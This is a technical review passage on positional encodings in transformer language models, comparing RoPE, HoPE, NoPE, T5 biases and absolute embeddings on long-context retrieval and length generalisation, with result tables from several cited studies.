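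HoPE (high-frequency rotary position encoding) doesn't rotate any pair of dimensions that would fail to complete a full turn within the training length. It resembles p-RoPE, but the training length, rather than a chosen fraction, sets the cut-off. In one test, the model received a list of sequences of about 12 tokens each, followed by the first eight tokens of the middle sequence, and had to complete that sequence.

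| Encoding | 30 sequences (about 360 tokens) | 60 sequences (about 720) | 80 sequences (about 960) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 77.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RoPE with YaRN | 65.2% | 50.8% | 39.4% |
| HoPE | 84.0% | 60.4% | 30.6% |
| HoPE with YaRN | 78.6% | 69.0% | 46.6% |

Chen and colleagues also changed the two groups of slow pairs separately. Averaged over six list lengths, accuracy was 23.8% with RoPE. It rose to 38.3% when they stopped rotating only the pairs that make between half a turn and a full turn, to 24.5% when they stopped only the slower ones, and to 60.2% when they stopped both. Replacing both groups with fast pairs lowered accuracy to 17.5%, so the model evidently needs some unrotated pairs to match content.

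HoPE doesn't solve dilution. In the 345M study, the full-attention model with HoPE found a single fact 75% of the time at 32K but only 1% at 64K. Multiplying the queries by a factor that grows slowly with position (1.14 at 32K) sharpened the model's attention and raised multi-key accuracy from 4% to 97% at 32K, and from 0% to 48% at 128K.

Sparse attention limits dilution by capping how many tokens each token can attend to. The main architecture in the study, HiLS, divides the context into chunks of 63 tokens, each with an extra landmark token that the model uses to look the chunk up. In each layer, a token can attend to the 512 most recent tokens and to at most 32 chunks, however long the input is. Hu and colleagues also set a stricter HoPE cut-off than the original and stopped rotating every pair that takes more than 4,096 tokens to complete a turn, which was nine of the 32 pairs.

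### When position is easier to decode but retrieval gets worse

The HiLS models allow a comparison of encodings within one architecture. The table shows each model's decodability score for positions within the 8K window and its accuracy averaged over the three retrieval tasks. The decodability score is the share of the constant-guess error that the probes remove.

| Encoding | Decodability | 8K | 16K | 32K | 128K | 512K |
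|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 47.5% | 89% | 67% | 22% | 1% | 0% |
| T5 biases | 36.7% | 92% | 88% | 82% | 65% | 63% |
| HoPE | 14.9% | 88% | 83% | 85% | 86% | 81% |
| RoPE | not reported | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Probes decoded position most accurately from the model with no positional encoding, but they were still off by about 1,060 tokens on average, compared with about 1,720 for HoPE.

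Decodability also rose during training. Between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, it increased from 40.3% to 47.5% in the NoPE model, but by only 0.6 points in the HoPE model. Over the same steps, the NoPE model's retrieval accuracy rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at 8K but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128K. Hu and colleagues interpret this as positional overfitting, in which a model learns to depend on positional patterns that hold only within the training window.

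They then tested whether the probes themselves worked beyond 8K by fitting them on positions up to 8,191, freezing them, and running them on new texts of 32,768 tokens. In the NoPE model, probes on the intermediate layers stayed fairly accurate to about 16K, and their errors grew towards 32K. Retrieval declined over a similar range, which fits the overfitting explanation. But the T5 model's probes also lost accuracy towards 32K, while its retrieval fell only from 88% to 82%.

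A frozen probe can also fail because it doesn't extrapolate, even if the activations still contain the index. A small network fitted only to indices below 8,192 wasn't trained on activations at index 30,000. Training a new probe on positions up to 32K would help distinguish this failure from a loss of position information in the activations.

Across the NoPE, T5 and HoPE models, higher decodability went with a larger change at 64K in attention entropy, which measures how widely a token spreads its attention. Models with higher decodability also ranked the chunks containing the answer less accurately at that length. The top-ranked chunk contained the required evidence 43% of the time with NoPE, 77% with T5 biases and 88% with HoPE. The NoPE model still placed at least 90% of the evidence among its top eight chunks, so it usually found the right text but often did not rank it first.

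This association across three configurations can't show that decodable position causes poor retrieval. Two unrelated measures would rank three models in exactly the same or exactly the opposite order a third of the time. The encodings also differ in other ways that could affect both measures. A causal test would remove the positional information from one model and check whether its retrieval at long lengths improved.

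Some of the results also fit the overfitting account poorly. After 10,000 steps, position was only 3.6 points more decodable in the NoPE model than in the fully trained T5 model, but the NoPE model's accuracy at 128K was 23 points lower. Under full attention, position was less decodable with HoPE than with NoPE, but the HoPE model still failed at 64K, so low decodability is not enough for good retrieval.

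### Does NoPE generalise better?

The case for NoPE comes mainly from Kazemnejad and colleagues, who trained models with about 107 million parameters on ten small tasks, including copying, addition and sorting. For the tasks they generated themselves, they trained on lengths up to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40. NoPE had the best average ranking on longer inputs, followed by T5 biases. ALiBi ranked in the middle, and RoPE and absolute embeddings did poorly. The absolute embeddings were sinusoidal, not learned, so untrained rows can't explain their poor result.

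NoPE's advantage was more limited in three models with about a billion parameters, trained on code in windows of 1,024 tokens. RoPE's perplexity rose sharply beyond the training length, while NoPE's and ALiBi's stayed stable up to almost twice that length. Beyond that, ALiBi was more stable than NoPE.

Wang and colleagues found an even smaller margin. Their NoPE model, trained on 2,048 tokens, could handle inputs about 20% longer before perplexity rose significantly, compared with 10% for RoPE. The failure coincided with attention spreading over more tokens. Multiplying all the attention logits by 1.2 reduced NoPE's perplexity on books at 4K from 327 to 16.0, close to the 14.6 it achieved at 2K. RoPE with YaRN reached 14.5 at 4K and 17.1 at 16K. No single scaling factor they tested got NoPE below 198 at 16K. The two models therefore need different corrections, and NoPE loses its advantage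 once RoPE uses YaRN.

NoPE also did poorly in tests by Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (*TRA*, 2025). They trained four-layer models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and counted an answer as correct only if every token was right. In the induction task, the model has to give the symbol that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

| Encoding | Induction, 50–100 tokens | Copying, 50–100 tokens | Either task, over 100 tokens |
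|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 13.4% | 12.4% | 0% |
| RoPE | 7.9% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Learned relative biases | 0.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Learned absolute table | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |

NoPE again scores best of the four, but too low to qualify as successful generalisation. Opper and colleagues suggest that the signal from the token that anchors its count becomes too diluted on longer inputs, but this is a conjecture because they didn't measure the count directly. Their own attention mechanism, which discards irrelevant tokens before it measures distance, scored at least 98% on both tasks at up to 300 tokens, so a model of this size can solve them.

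The comparison with absolute embeddings changes when training covers every index. Huang and colleagues placed each short training input at a random offset within a longer position table, so that training reached every row. They trained on lengths up to 50 and tested on lengths from 101 to 150. Their theory predicts that absolute embeddings will generalise on a wider class of tasks than NoPE, and their experiments supported this. One example is recognising strings that contain an even number of "a"s and nothing else. A position table can alternate between two vectors for odd and even indices, whereas a NoPE model has to derive this distinction from context. A learned table can therefore support a general rule if training reaches all its rows, which limits the claim that absolute embeddings lead to memorisation.

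Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between learning a task and extending it to longer inputs. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, for example, proposes removing the embeddings only after training.

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) found that a NoPE model had higher perplexity than a RoPE model throughout training and was slower to develop heads that attend to a fixed offset. In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025), a NoPE model did no better than chance on a swap-tracking task when training started at the full length of 256. When training started at 32 and the length doubled in steps, the model reached 100% accuracy, and its accuracy dropped less than a RoPE model's each time the length doubled.

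*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) tested whether training on longer examples of one task helps a model handle longer inputs in a related task. RoPE consistently outperformed NoPE in these tests.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering nine encodings and three model sizes, with training sizes up to 32 and test sizes up to 256. No encoding succeeded on every task. Sinusoids generalised when the model had to look up an item by its index in a limited range, and relative encodings generalised on the induction task. Only NoPE generalised when the task was to check brackets nested to any depth, and only in one of five runs at a single model size.
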